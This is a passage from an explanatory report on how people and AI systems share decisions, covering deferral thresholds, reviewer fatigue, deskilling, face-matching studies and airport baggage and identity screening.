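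The pair beat its better member only in the last two rows, where the person and the AI were fairly close in ability. In the first row, even a perfect combination would have improved on the AI by only 0.3, while the way people actually used its answers lowered the result by 1.5. A much weaker partner can add little but do a lot of harm. In the 70% baggage row, the AI was the weaker partner. Zhou reports a gain of about 70%, but that is relative to the AI alone, and people might have done slightly better without the AI. Shared errors, such as those that Carragher and Hancock found, make the real limit lower than the one in the table.

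Some people beat the AI when they have its help, but this is weaker evidence of teamwork than it appears. In the experiment by Kokje and colleagues with 94 people, 30 scored higher than the model when they had its answers and believed it to be 95% accurate. In the round without AI, 30 scores also beat the model. Each round had only 48 pairs, so some of these people were lucky and others were good at matching faces. Kokje and colleagues also mention later research by Carragher's group, in which the people who equalled or beat the AI with its help tended to have been better at the task without it. Choosing skilled staff may therefore improve a joint system more than redesigning its screen.

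The gains in the ultrasound simulations by Konuk's team relied on opinions that doctors had formed without seeing the AI's answer, so a hospital that shows doctors the answer can't assume it will get the same gains.

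## How the number and mix of deferred cases affects the person

The AI affects a person's work even if they never see its answer, because its threshold determines how many cases they get and what kind. Salehi and colleagues tested this by varying the deferral rate in a face-matching task. Higher deferral rates were associated with higher sensitivity and workload, but lower throughput and less trust in the AI.

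The lower trust is understandable, since a system that often hands over its work seems less capable, even if it is only cautious. The higher sensitivity is harder to interpret, because an AI that defers more gives the person more cases and also easier ones, as it passes on cases in which its confidence was fairly high. People may have paid more attention when they had more to do, or the average case may have been easier.

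*Evaluating Trustworthiness of AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems* (2023), a later airport simulation by the same research group, again required participants to give their own judgement first, because the group had found that this increased accuracy. Sessions lasted about 30 minutes, roughly as long as an officer spends at the document desk, so the results provide little evidence about what happens over a whole day.

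### What filtering does to the mix

When an AI clears the low-scoring cases, targets become more common among the rest. In the earlier example with 10,000 cases, one in 200 of all cases was a target, compared with one in 23 deferred cases. With the lower threshold, meant to reduce misses, only one in 82 deferred cases was a target.

The example assumed that the person would catch 90% of the deferred targets at either threshold. With the lower threshold, 49 targets reach the person instead of 45. If the larger number of mostly harmless cases reduces the person's sensitivity from 90% to below 83%, the pair catches fewer targets than with the higher threshold, even though the person does almost four times the work.

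The errors that get past a strict threshold are also harder for people to spot. Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, studied four commercial face-recognition algorithms of similar accuracy. From almost nine million comparisons of different people, they picked pairs that each algorithm would wrongly match at thresholds of varying strictness. They then showed each of 801 untrained volunteers 12 pairs, nine of different people and three of the same person, without revealing the algorithm's answer.

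| How often the algorithm wrongly matches two people | Such pairs that reviewers also accepted | Reviewers' discrimination (d′) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 8.5% | 1.81 |
| 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | about 10% | 1.70 |
| 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million | 21% | 1.24 |

Strict thresholds are still much safer, even though they make human oversight less effective, as Edakoth and colleagues warn. Out of a million pairs of different people, a threshold with a false-match rate of 1 in 1,000 lets through 1,000 pairs, and reviewers with these error rates would accept about 88 of them. At a rate of 1 in 100,000, the threshold lets through ten pairs, and reviewers would accept about two.

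Human review also had a drawback in this test, because the volunteers failed to recognise a third of the pairs that showed the same person. They saw three times as many pairs of different people as pairs of the same person, which may have made them suspicious. But if border officers made this error at a similar rate, checking every match would hold up a huge number of genuine travellers.

Some algorithms left errors that were easier for reviewers to catch. Reviewers accepted about 17% of the hardest pairs from two algorithms and 29% from another. Edakoth and colleagues suggest that buyers consider this when choosing software. That seems sensible, but each figure is based on only three pairs of faces, so a buyer would need a much larger test.

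Professional reviewers have the same difficulty. Biometric Update's *Hire the right people to be in the facial recognition loop* reports a test in which passport officers were wrong about 20% of the time. Reviewers were wrong about half the time when software had picked the possible impostor from a gallery for looking like the applicant.

### Why people miss rare targets

*Automated face recognition assists with low-prevalence face identity mismatches* (Mueller, Hancock and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment by Papesh and Goldinger on how the rarity of mismatches affects face matching. Participants missed 25% of mismatches when half of the pairs showed different people, and nearly 50% when only a tenth did. Later research found a similar effect in professionals.

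Signal detection theory offers an explanation. Someone who wants to be right as often as possible should lean towards the more common answer. Suppose a person's discrimination is 1.4, about the same as that of the volunteers who judged faces without labels in the study by Howard's team. If half of the pairs are mismatches, a person using the criterion that maximises accuracy will miss 24% of them. If a tenth are mismatches, the criterion that maximises accuracy is different, and a person using it will miss 81% of them. Matching pairs then make up 90% of the total, so getting almost all of them right outweighs the extra missed mismatches.

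By this standard, people who miss half of the rare mismatches are leaning towards "match" less than they should. But a border agency shouldn't want its officers to maximise accuracy, because admitting an impostor is far worse than delaying a genuine traveller. Managers who judge officers by overall accuracy or speed encourage them to miss impostors.

Not every experiment has found that rarity increases misses. Kokje and colleagues cite two studies in which rarity had no significant effect on performance, and note that Papesh and Goldinger gave people feedback on their accuracy, while those two studies did not. In their own experiment, 78 people judged three blocks of 40 pairs with an AI's help. Mismatches made up 50% of the pairs in one block, 10% in another and 5% in the third. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the blocks, though people leaned towards answering "match" in the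 two with few mismatches.

This is weak evidence that rarity is harmless, because 5% of 40 is only two pairs. People were generally worse at mismatches than at matches, and the extra drop in the 10% block narrowly missed statistical significance. The bias towards answering "match" is the more consistent finding across these studies, and at a border it lets impostors through.

### Checking an AI that is nearly always right

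Selective deferral reduces this problem by removing many of the harmless cases, while human sign-off keeps them all. In the earlier passport gate example, with two impostors per 1,000 travellers, an officer who sees only the referrals meets one impostor in about 56 travellers. An officer who has to confirm every "match" before the gate opens meets one in about 4,500. If each check takes ten seconds, the second officer spends more than 12 hours confirming correct matches for every impostor they meet.

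Mueller and colleagues tested people in a milder version of this situation. Participants judged 160 pairs of faces, including 16 mismatches. They judged each pair alone and then again with help from a real face-recognition system, which got every pair right. The researchers told participants that about 10% of the pairs were mismatches and that the system had been over 99.9% accurate on earlier pairs. One group of 54 saw the system's similarity score, and another of 56 saw only its verdict.

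Nobody matched the system's perfect accuracy. Scores and verdicts helped accuracy about equally, but people who saw verdicts were more biased towards "match", even in the judgements they made before seeing the verdict on each pair. This bias was already strong in the first 40 pairs, but developed much more slowly in the group that saw scores.

A third group of 111 people, who had no help from a computer, leaned towards "match" about as much as the group that saw verdicts, so the stream of "match" verdicts may not have created the bias. Rare mismatches may have biased everyone, with the scores protecting people from some of the effect. An officer who sees a score just above the cutoff can tell that this "match" is less certain than the last 20, but couldn't tell this from a verdict alone.

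An organisation can also make errors less rare by adding test cases with known answers. If one case in 50 is a test, the reviewer has a reason to keep looking, and the organisation learns how often the reviewer misses errors. But the tests have to resemble the AI's real errors. A reviewer who catches every obviously mismatched pair may still accept the similar-looking pairs that the software wrongly matches.

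### When deferrals arrive faster than people can clear them

Suppose an AI assesses 360 cases an hour and defers 10% of them. Two reviewers can each clear 20 deferrals an hour, so together they can handle 40 and they receive 36. Then the number of cases doubles for two hours.

| Hour | Cases deferred | Cases reviewed | Waiting at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 to 9 | 36 | 36 | 0 |
| 9 to 10 | 72 | 40 | 32 |
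| 10 to 11 | 72 | 40 | 64 |
| 11 to 12 | 36 | 40 | 60 |
| 12 to 1 | 36 | 40 | 56 |

A case that arrives at 11 o'clock has to wait more than an hour and a half. The average deferral rate left the reviewers almost no spare capacity, even though it seemed manageable. They reduce the backlog by only four cases an hour, so they need 16 hours to clear the backlog from a two-hour rush.

The AI could avoid the backlog by deferring only 5% of cases during the rush. It would then decide 72 extra cases itself, preferably those it was least unsure about. If the AI is wrong on 10% of these and the reviewers would have been wrong on 5%, the change causes between three and four additional errors. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the harm delay could do, such as making a passenger miss a flight or letting a harmful post reach more readers.

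*Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) studies this trade-off for social media. In the spring of 2023, Facebook had about 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers, or four million posts per reviewer. A reviewer who checked one post a minute for 160 hours a month would get through fewer than 10,000, or at most about one post in 400.

Platforms usually send reviewers the posts whose scores fall in a fixed middle band. Lykouris and Weng identify two problems with this. The band doesn't adjust as the numbers of posts and reviewers change, as in the example above. It is also based only on how harmful a post is expected to be, although the benefit of a review depends on how much harm the reviewer might prevent.

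Suppose half of the posts of one type each do 1 unit of harm, and the other half each bring 1 unit of benefit. The expected net harm is zero, so these posts are borderline. Without review, the platform loses an average of 0.5 units per post whether it keeps or removes them all. Now suppose nine in ten posts of another type each bring 3 units of benefit, while the tenth does 10 units of harm. Keeping these posts is clearly better than removing them, but the harmful ones still cause an average loss of 1 unit per post. Reviewing this type therefore prevents twice as much loss per post as reviewing the borderline type.

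Lykouris and Weng's rule estimates this avoidable loss over the time people are likely to view the post. It sends the post to a reviewer if the loss, multiplied by a weight, is greater than the number of posts of the same type already waiting, so a post needs a higher estimated loss when more are waiting. Reviewers then take a post from the type with the most posts waiting, after an adjustment for how long that type takes to review. In simulations, this approach did substantially better than rules that ignored the queue.

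*To Defer or Not to Defer?* applies a similar idea to language models that answer questions. Its rule is to defer a question when the expected cost of a wrong answer is greater than the full cost of adding the question to the queue. That cost includes the expert's time and all the extra waiting, and depends on the backlog and how much of the working period is left.

Suppose a wrong answer costs 100, an expert's attention costs 5, each question costs 1 for every minute it waits, and the expert takes two minutes per question on average. For the last question of the day, the formulas give these thresholds:

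| Questions already waiting | Cost of deferring | Defer if the model's chance of being right is below |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 94% |
| 5 | 16 | 84% |
| 20 | 46 | 54% |

Chow's rule had a fixed penalty for deferring, but here the penalty rises with every question in the queue. It would usually be even higher earlier in the day, because an extra question also delays those that arrive after it.

Both methods also have to learn how accurate the AI is, and they see the right answer only for cases a person has reviewed. If the AI happens to be right in a few early cases at some level of confidence, the system may stop deferring at that level and never get the reviews that would correct its estimate. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* uses a pessimistic estimate of the model's accuracy until enough reviews have come back. Lykouris and Weng send some posts to review mainly to learn from their labels, but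 allow only one of these in the queue at a time so that learning doesn't take up too much of the reviewers' time.

Monitoring the queue of deferred cases has no advantage when experts can always keep up. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* found that, in tests with medical exam questions, a method that ignored the queue worked fine until questions arrived faster than experts could answer them. An organisation with plenty of spare staff can therefore use a fixed threshold for deferral.

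If the threshold moves with the backlog, two identical cases can get different treatment because one arrived at a busy time. These models leave out that disadvantage. It may be tolerable in content moderation, but at a border an impostor could choose to arrive during the morning rush, when the gate refers fewer people. An agency that adjusts its threshold this way should probably set a minimum and let the queue grow rather than go below it.

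Both models also assume that the human reviewer is always right. In practice, reviewers with a long queue may hurry, and they may get tired after several hours.

### Tired reviewers

*Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) gathers evidence that people's accuracy changes as they work. In a mammography workshop with 197 radiologists, specificity was 82.74% in the early morning and 71.70% in the late morning, so the share of healthy cases that raised a false alarm rose from 17% to 28%. Specificity alone doesn't show whether the radiologists had become worse at recognising cancer or more willing to report it. The additional false alarms are a problem for a screening service either way.

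Another study compared 117,402 draft reports by trainee radiologists with the final versions that senior staff had checked. The two versions became less similar as each day went on. Similarity recovered around lunchtime, but less so towards the end of the week. Changes to a report's wording are only a rough guide to whether the diagnosis was wrong.

Ordinary learning to defer does not account for changes in a person's accuracy over time, but Mou and colleagues let their estimate of it vary. Their system processes cases in order with a recurrent neural network, which carries a summary of earlier cases forward. The network also receives whether the expert's most recent known answer was correct. As the expert tires, the system defers fewer cases. A simpler version learns a separate deferral rule for each position in the sequence, such as the tenth case or the fortieth.

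| Task | How the simulated expert changed | Accuracy, ordinary method | Accuracy, recurrent network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | Sharp decline | 90.4% | 93.7% |
| Photographs | Temporary lapse | 91.5% | 93.7% |
| Photographs | Gradual changes | 93.9% | 94.8% |
| Tweets | Steady decline | 90.7% | 92.1% |
| Tweets | Warm-up, then fatigue | 91.1% | 92.5% |
| Tweets | Improvement with practice | 93.0% | 93.9% |

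The method was also tested on chest X-rays, with one model for each weekday. The system was scored on how well it ranked patients with a condition above those without it, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The score rose from 0.792 to 0.836 under one simulated pattern of fatigue and from 0.774 to 0.806 under another.

All the experts in these results were simulated, often with exaggerated fatigue. For the photographs, the researchers copied the accuracy curves of three online workers, chosen from the 18 out of 2,571 whose accuracy had dropped by more than ten percentage points between the first and second halves of a session. The other 99% had no such drop, though a session of 200 images is much shorter than a working day. When the researchers replayed the three workers' real answers, the gains were 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points, and the smallest could have been due to chance.

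For the X-rays, Mou and colleagues took the daily pattern from the trainees' reports and scaled it to the accuracy of real radiologists. The resulting changes were too small to alter any deferral decisions over the week, so they amplified the changes in what they call a stress test. The test shows that the method can follow a large change in accuracy, but a hospital might gain nothing from it if its radiologists tire only as much as in the original figures.

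Most of the benefit came from knowing how far into the session the expert was. With the expert whose performance declined sharply, the recurrent network beat the ordinary method by 3.3 points, and by 3.0 points without feedback on whether the expert was right. A hospital might therefore get much of the benefit from a simple rule, such as deferring less in the last hour of a shift. Feedback became more useful when the expert had an unexpected bad spell.

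A system that tracks the expert's fatigue still doesn't account for how its own deferrals add to it. Suppose an expert is right on 95% of the first 50 cases they see in a day and 75% of any after that. The AI is right on 90% of the 50 morning cases and 60% of the 50 afternoon cases. A system that decides case by case would defer all 100, because the expert is always more likely to be right, and would average 85 correct answers. If the AI instead keeps the morning cases and defers the afternoon ones, the average is 92.5, and the expert does half the work.

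*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* trains a system to plan ahead in this way. The system counts the cases it has deferred and learns by trial and error over long simulated sessions, within limits on how many cases it may defer. The simulated expert improves during a short warm-up, then declines along an S-shaped curve. Only deferred cases tire the expert, who starts each session fresh and cannot recover during it.

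This system was more accurate than four earlier methods, whatever share of cases the AI kept. But the earlier methods assumed that the expert's accuracy was constant, so a simulation built around fatigue was bound to put them at a disadvantage. The simulated fatigue was also severe. In the test with the most images, the expert's accuracy peaked at between 80% and 100% and declined towards a floor of 40% to 50% in a session of at most 200 photographs.

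Neither method has yet had a trial with working clinicians. A trial would have to deal with how staff feel about a system that records when each of them starts making mistakes. Mou and colleagues warn that employers could use these records to monitor individuals. They also note that human oversight weakens when the system takes over more cases, so experts should be able to override it. The system also has to send tired experts an occasional case to detect when they have recovered.

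### Losing practice on routine cases

A person who stops doing part of a job for months may get worse at it, whereas fatigue usually wears off by the next day. Under selective deferral, the effect depends partly on staffing. If software clears three-quarters of the scans and a hospital keeps all its radiologists, each of them reads a quarter as many as before. If the hospital cuts its staff in proportion, each radiologist reads as many scans as before, but hardly any easy ones. Trainees may suffer most, since they learn what a normal scan looks like from easy cases.

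The best-known evidence on loss of skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced software to highlight possible growths on the live video. They compared examinations done without the software in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648. All 19 doctors were experienced, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

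Omer Ahmad, a gastroenterologist in London, wrote in a comment published with the study that the findings should temper enthusiasm for adopting such software quickly. Other researchers were more doubtful that the software was the cause. The study was observational, so anything else that changed at the centres between the two periods could have affected the result. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London noted that the number of colonoscopies had risen from 795 to 1,382, and said the heavier workload could have tired the doctors or left them less time for each patient.

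One of the study's own figures supports this doubt. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of the 734 later examinations that used the software, which was also lower than the rate before its introduction. Such software usually increases detection, so the patients or the working conditions had probably changed too. Loss of skill could still explain part of the decline, but six percentage points seems too high an estimate of its effect.

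These doctors still saw routine cases. They carried out every examination themselves while the software pointed things out, which is closer to human sign-off than to selective deferral. The study is therefore evidence about people who get used to help and then have to work without it. A radiologist who reads only the cases the software passes on faces a different risk, which may take years to appear.

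Routine cases may also do little to maintain skill. Mueller and colleagues describe research by Wirth and Carbon in which German passport officers matched faces better than novices, but officers with longer service did worse than newer ones. The officers' advantage over novices may have come from their initial training. An officer who lets an impostor through rarely finds out, and so learns little from years of practice. Where people rarely learn of their mistakes, losing routine cases would do little harm to their skill, and training on cases with known answers would help more than a large caseload.

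A hospital that wants to keep its staff in practice can send them a random sample of the cases its AI would have cleared. The same sample can serve as the audit of missed targets described earlier, and it gives up-to-date figures for the staff's accuracy. Reading these cases uses some of the time the AI saves. If the AI would clear 75% of scans and radiologists read a tenth of those, the hospital avoids 67.5% of readings instead of 75%.

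## Airport security screening

Software examines the scans of checked bags, and people deal only with the bags it does not clear. Real bombs are so rare that almost all the evidence on how well this works comes from tests with planted or simulated ones.

### The route of a checked bag

According to the National Research Council, a computed tomography (CT) scanner at a typical American airport takes X-ray cross-sections of a bag, and software searches them for anything that might be an explosive.

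| Step | Who can clear the bag | Where an uncleared bag goes |
|---|---|---|
| Scan and automatic alarm | Software | On-screen station |
| On-screen alarm resolution | Officer looking at the images | Inspection room |
| Inspection room | Officer with the bag itself | Bomb disposal team |

A bag that passes any of these steps goes to the aircraft. At the on-screen station, the officer can clear some or all of the regions the software marked. In the inspection room, officers look at the suspicious item directly or swab it for traces of explosive.

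Some bags skip the on-screen step and go straight to the inspection room. This happens when a bag contains something that could shield an explosive from the X-rays, because the image doesn't show what the officer needs to see. It also happens when the baggage system has lost track of a bag's identity, because nobody can be sure which image belongs to it.

The officer at the screen views the same scan that the software analyses, but knows more about ordinary objects. Many false alarms come from creams, gels and powders, or from several harmless items that the software has merged into one suspicious mass. A person may recognise these at a glance. Swabs taken in the inspection room add new evidence, because they can detect substances that no X-ray image shows.

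As in the earlier two-stage example, the sensitivities multiply, because a bomb is caught only if all three steps flag it. If each step flags 95% of the bombs that reach it, the three together catch 86%.

### The San Francisco test

In 1995 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began trying out an early CT scanner, the InVision CTX-5000 SP, at airports in San Francisco, Atlanta and Manila. The National Academies' *Baseline Characteristics of Explosives-Detection Systems Based on X-ray-Computed Tomography* gives results from San Francisco, where testers measured detection with 131 samples and false alarms with ordinary passengers' bags.

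| | Detection rate, as a share of the rate required | False-alarm rate, as a share of the rate permitted |
|---|---|---|
| Machine alone | 102% | 150% |
| Machine with operators | 89% | 5% |

The required and permitted rates are secret, so these percentages give only an upper limit on how many bombs the machine found. In the laboratory, the same model reached 106% of the required detection rate. No machine can find more than 100% of the bombs, so the requirement cannot be much above 94%. The machine and its operators together therefore caught at most about 84% of the test bombs.

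The operators cleared roughly one in eight of the bombs that the machine had flagged, and about 29 in 30 of its false alarms. These rates correspond to a discrimination (d′) of about 3.0, roughly twice that of the volunteers who matched faces without help in the experiments described earlier. The operators were good at the task, but their decisions still brought detection below the standard that the machine had met. A person who can only clear alarms cannot raise the detection rate, however skilled they are.

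The operators were still well worth having if the airport could not search every alarmed bag. If a machine caught 90% of bombs and raised false alarms on 20% of harmless bags, operators like those in San Francisco would cut the false alarms to 0.7% and reduce detection to 79%. Under the standard bell-curve model, raising the machine's threshold to reach the same false-alarm rate would reduce detection to about 36%.

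With so few samples, the share of flagged bombs that operators would clear in the long run could plausibly be anywhere from 8% to 20%. The staff also presumably knew that test bombs were coming, since these were open tests, but blind tests at San Francisco and Atlanta showed the same tendency. The machine's false-alarm rate is ambiguous because the chapter's text describes it as up to 150% "higher than" the standard, which would make it two and a half times the permitted rate instead of one and a half.

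In the first test, resolving an alarm took an average of 50 seconds, so one operator could handle 72 alarms an hour. The scanner could process 245 bags an hour in the laboratory. The National Academies concluded that frequent alarms and slow resolution together limited how many bags the whole system could handle.

The National Research Council's *Human Factors* (1999) criticised the FAA for certifying screening equipment without its operators. It recommended a standard for the two together, because a machine's laboratory performance is only an upper bound on its performance in an airport. It also explained that clearing an alarm is hard because an operator who recognises the marked object as harmless still has to search the rest of the image, since a terrorist could pack a decoy to draw attention away from a smaller bomb. Meanwhile, passengers and managers want the queue to move. In many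 places annual screener turnover was above 100%, and some machines handled so few bags that their operators risked losing their skills.

### Looking again or opening the bag

In cabin baggage screening, a screener has traditionally looked at every image, mainly for guns, knives and bombs. Explosives-detection software puts a red frame around anything suspicious. The airport can then let the screener decide whether the alarm is real, which is called on-screen alarm resolution, or send every bag that triggers an alarm to a second officer, who swabs or opens it. Researchers call the second option "automated decision", although the software decides only that the bag will be searched.

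In *Automation in airport security X-ray screening of cabin baggage* (2018), Hättenschwiler, Sterchi and colleagues tested screeners from two international airports. Searching every bag that the software flagged gave better detection than having screeners resolve alarms on screen or work without the software. It raised the false-alarm rate slightly, to a level the researchers considered acceptable in operation. Experienced screeners were already good at finding complete bombs, so the software helped them only with bare explosives, which have no wires or detonator and can look like any lump of organic material. The software helped screeners with less than a year in the job detect both.

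Bare explosives matter because a terrorist could carry them through the checkpoint and add the other parts later. On-screen resolution also failed worst for bare explosives in an experiment with 122 screeners, reported in *Automation reliability, human–machine system performance, and operator compliance* (Hügli, Merks and Schwaninger, 2020). Hügli summarised it in *Science & Security Issue 25* (2021), the newsletter of the Swiss research centre CASRA. The experiment simulated three versions of the software. The first resembled products then in use, the second raised fewer alarms, and the third was like the first but checked only a quarter of the bags.

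| Software | Explosives flagged | Harmless bags flagged | Alarms that were real | Alarms that screeners accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like products in use | 86% | 20% | 30% | 28% |
| Fewer alarms | 60% | 5% | 50% | 48% |
| A quarter of bags checked | 21% | 5% | 30% | 32% |

The last two columns are nearly equal, as they would be with perfect judgement, but the screeners accepted some false alarms and dismissed many real ones. With the first version, they dismissed about half of the true alarms on bare explosives. Psychologists call this the cry-wolf effect, in which people who have met many false alarms start to ignore real ones. The screeners still accepted true alarms more often than false ones, and they cleared most of the false ones.

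CASRA advises airports to tell screeners to send every alarmed bag to a search if fewer than half of the alarms are real, which is probably always the case in practice. Airports insert stored images of threats into real scans and run covert tests, so 1–2% of the images a screener sees contain explosives, nearly all simulated. At 1%, only 4% of the alarms from the first version would be real, and 11% of those from the second. At that rate, software that flagged 80% of explosives would have to flag fewer than about 0.8% of harmless bags for more than half of its alarms to be real.

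Screeners dismiss more true alarms and miss more bombs when the images are harder. In *Benefits of Decision Support Systems in Relation to Task Difficulty*, Huegli, Merks and Schwaninger (2022) gave 100 screeners simulated images of bags and trays, with the bombs inside laptops and other electrical goods. The software flagged 75% of the bombs and 9% of the harmless images. When the electronics were in separate trays, screeners dismissed 42% of the true alarms and missed 60% of the bombs the software had not flagged. When the electronics stayed in the bags, as some modern checkpoints allow, these figures rose to 54% and 82%.

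We can use these results to estimate what would have happened if every bag that triggered an alarm had been searched. In the table, we assume that a search finds any bomb in the bag and that screeners treat the other bags as they did in the experiment.

| Electronics | Treatment of alarms | Bombs found | Harmless bags searched |
|---|---|---|---|
| In trays | Screener decides | 54% | 9% |
| In trays | Search every one | 85% | 17% |
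| In bags | Screener decides | 39% | 3% |
| In bags | Search every one | 80% | 12% |

When electronics stay in bags, letting screeners overrule the alarms halves the number of bombs found and avoids about nine searches for every 100 harmless bags. A real search would miss some bombs, so the true benefit of searching is smaller than in the table, but only a very poor search would reverse the result.

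A red frame can also draw attention away from something else in the bag. Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems*, tested 112 screeners and analysed the results of 99. The software looked only for explosives, but the screeners had to find guns and knives as well. For one group, all the false alarms were on bags with nothing forbidden in them, while for another they were all on bags with a gun or knife outside the red frame. The second group's miss rate for knives was about eight percentage points higher than the first's. It did not do significantly worse on guns, which are easier to see.

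A screener who works out that the framed object is harmless may stop searching the bag. Only half of the knives in the second group's images came with a misplaced frame, so if those frames caused the whole drop in detection, they lowered detection of those knives by about 16 percentage points. A third group's results make this explanation less certain. Its software misplaced frames for only a quarter of the knives, yet the group found about as few knives as the second. The researchers suggest that a mixture of errors is harder to get used to. With about 33 people in each group, some of the difference could also be due to chance.

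The case for on-screen resolution is mostly about staff and queues. If a lane handles 200 bags an hour, software flags 20% of them, and each search takes three minutes, searching every flagged bag takes two hours of work for every hour the lane is open. At 5% it takes half an hour, which one officer could easily manage. In simulations cited by CASRA, airports could search 5% of bags without extra staff. Cabin-baggage software used to flag between 6% and 20% of harmless bags, but in 2021 airports and manufacturers expected CT scanners to flag fewer than 5%. If they do, the main argument for letting screeners overrule explosives alarms no longer applies.

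European law has moved the same way. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2023/566* (2023) requires airports to resolve alarms from explosives-detection scanners by screening the bag again with an additional method. The exception is for scanners installed before July 2023 that work without software for detecting other prohibited items, where a screener may still clear an alarm by judgement unless it is unclear what the object is.

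### Viewing only the bags that cause an alarm

The same regulation lets airports screen most cabin bags without a person viewing the images. With ordinary X-ray equipment, a screener must view each image. With an explosives-detection scanner, either a screener views each image or automated prohibited items detection (APID) software analyses it. If neither the scanner nor the APID software raises an alarm, the bag can go through without anyone seeing its image. This alarm-only viewing makes cabin screening a form of selective deferral, much like the screening of checked bags.

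An explosives alarm from a scanner with APID software requires another screening method, as above, but an APID alarm, for a knife for example, has to be resolved "to the satisfaction of the screener", so the screener could clear it on the screen. Misplaced frames could therefore still be a problem. If the software frames an umbrella in a bag that also contains a knife, the screener may clear the umbrella and overlook the knife, and nobody else will look at that bag.

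As of 28 July 2026, the equipment list of the European Civil Aviation Conference (ECAC, 2026) contained two approved products: SeeTrue's software for the Analogic and Rapiscan CT scanner sold as the ConneCT or 920CT, and Smiths Detection's software for its own HI-SCAN 6040 CTiX. ECAC gave notice of the first approval in January and the second in April. Both products meet Standard 1, one of three standards for this software. Each approval specifies the software versions, scanner models and tray part numbers it covers.

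The list supports the vendors' claims of approval. Bielby (2026), in *Passenger Terminal Today*, reports that the Smiths product has approval for alarm-only work and had earlier national approvals in the Netherlands and Germany. But the list does not give a detection or false-alarm rate for either product, and the regulation leaves the required rates to a separate Commission decision. An outsider can therefore confirm that a product passed, but cannot tell how many knives it misses or how many bags it sends to a screener.

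American trials have gone less far. According to SeeTrue (2026), the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs US airport checkpoints, demonstrated the company's "Image on Alarm Only" software at Nashville in June, after laboratory tests and an earlier demonstration at Las Vegas. In a second release, dated 7 July, SeeTrue (2026) announced that the TSA had certified its software for the ConneCT scanner and that several airports serving World Cup host cities had installed it. That release describes software that shows its findings to the scanner's operator, so officers may still view the bags it does not flag. Both announcements come from the vendor, and the Nashville one includes no performance figures.

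Many airports already have the equipment for wider use. *TSA's New Security Scanners Could Mean Stricter Carry-On Size Limits* (AFAR) reports that the TSA had installed 1,162 CT scanners at 296 airports by 6 July.

Whether alarm-only viewing is safe depends on how many bombs screeners now find in bags that the software would clear. The results differed widely between the experiments with explosives software. In the 2025 experiment, the software flagged 75% of the bombs, while the screeners and software together found 90–93%. The screeners therefore found at least three-fifths of the bombs that the software missed, and alarm-only viewing would have lost all of those. In the 2022 experiment, screeners found 40% of the bombs that the software missed when electronics lay in trays, but only 18% when electronics stayed in the bags. With electronics in the bags, searching every alarmed bag regardless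 of the screeners' judgment would have found 75% of the bombs, nearly twice as many as the screeners and software found together.

In 2021, CASRA advised that screeners keep checking every image for guns, knives and bombs, even where bags that trigger an alarm automatically go to a search. That advice predates the current products, which are designed to detect more than explosives and may be much better. If screeners viewed only the images that trigger an alarm, a larger share of those images should contain real or simulated threats, which may help with the tendency to miss rare targets. Nobody has published the rates needed to tell whether these benefits outweigh the loss of a screener's check on all the other images.

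Auditing the bags that the software clears is also harder than auditing cleared mammograms. A hospital that checks enough cleared scans will eventually find cancers, but an airport could open cleared bags for years without finding a bomb, so it has to plant its own targets. Covert tests, in which people carry dummy weapons through the checkpoint, measure the software and the screener together, including the software's misses. Inserting a stored image of a gun into the scan of a bag that has already caused an alarm tests only the screener.

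### Checking faces against documents

Before screening, American travellers have to prove who they are. At many checkpoints they scan an identity document at a machine called CAT-2, which takes a live photograph and compares it with the picture on the document. If the two match, the traveller goes on to screening, and if they don't, a TSA officer resolves the mismatch. Travellers can decline the photograph.

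The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), the TSA's parent department, published test results for the TSA's facial recognition technology in January 2025. Nextgov's *TSA’s facial recognition tech is highly accurate, review says* (2025) reports that the tests involved more than 1,600 volunteers in 2023 and 2024. Both the camera and the face matching worked more than 99% of the time, and a check took 23 seconds on average. Face matching succeeded for 98% of volunteers who identified as Black and, according to MeriTalk, for more than 99% of those who identified as white.

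DHS found no significant variation in the results by race. However, officers deal only with the failures, and by these figures about 2% of Black travellers would need an officer's check, compared with less than 1% of white travellers. The extra check may take only a minute, but it still falls more often on one group, as with the loan applicants discussed earlier.

These success rates cover only genuine travellers, so they do not show how well the system stops impostors. According to a May 2025 government oversight report described by The Washington Times (2025), when CAT-2's method compares a traveller with one document, it accepts the wrong person less than once in 100,000 times and rejects the right person less than once in 100.

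If one traveller in 100,000 is an impostor and the system rejects 1% of genuine travellers, an officer will see about 1,000 genuine travellers for each impostor. Howard and colleagues' worry that officers will explain away failed matches applies strongly here. The figure for wrong acceptances may also be too low, because it probably describes people who don't particularly resemble each other, while a real impostor can choose the document of someone who looks similar.

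For members of its trusted-traveller programmes, the TSA also uses a second method, which compares the live photograph with those of all members expected at the airport that day, so the traveller need not show a document. According to the oversight report, the false acceptance rate for this method is three in 1,000, at least 300 times the rate for comparison with a single document. Much of that difference could come from the number of comparisons. If each comparison has a one in 100,000 chance of a false match, comparing a face with 300 others gives about a 0.3% chance of at least one. A busier airport would need a stricter threshold to keep the same error rate, and would then send more genuine travellers to an officer.

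In the DHS tests of Touchless ID, a version of this service, the software that checks whether a photograph contains a face worked only 93% of the time. ExecutiveGov's *Report Details Accuracy, Reliability of DHS Facial Recognition Tech* gives a range of 88% to 97%, and says that the TSA added a manual photograph step while it evaluated other software. Face matching was more than 99% accurate, so most of the travellers who needed help had failed before the system compared any faces. An officer who treated every failure as a sign of an impostor would nearly always be wrong.

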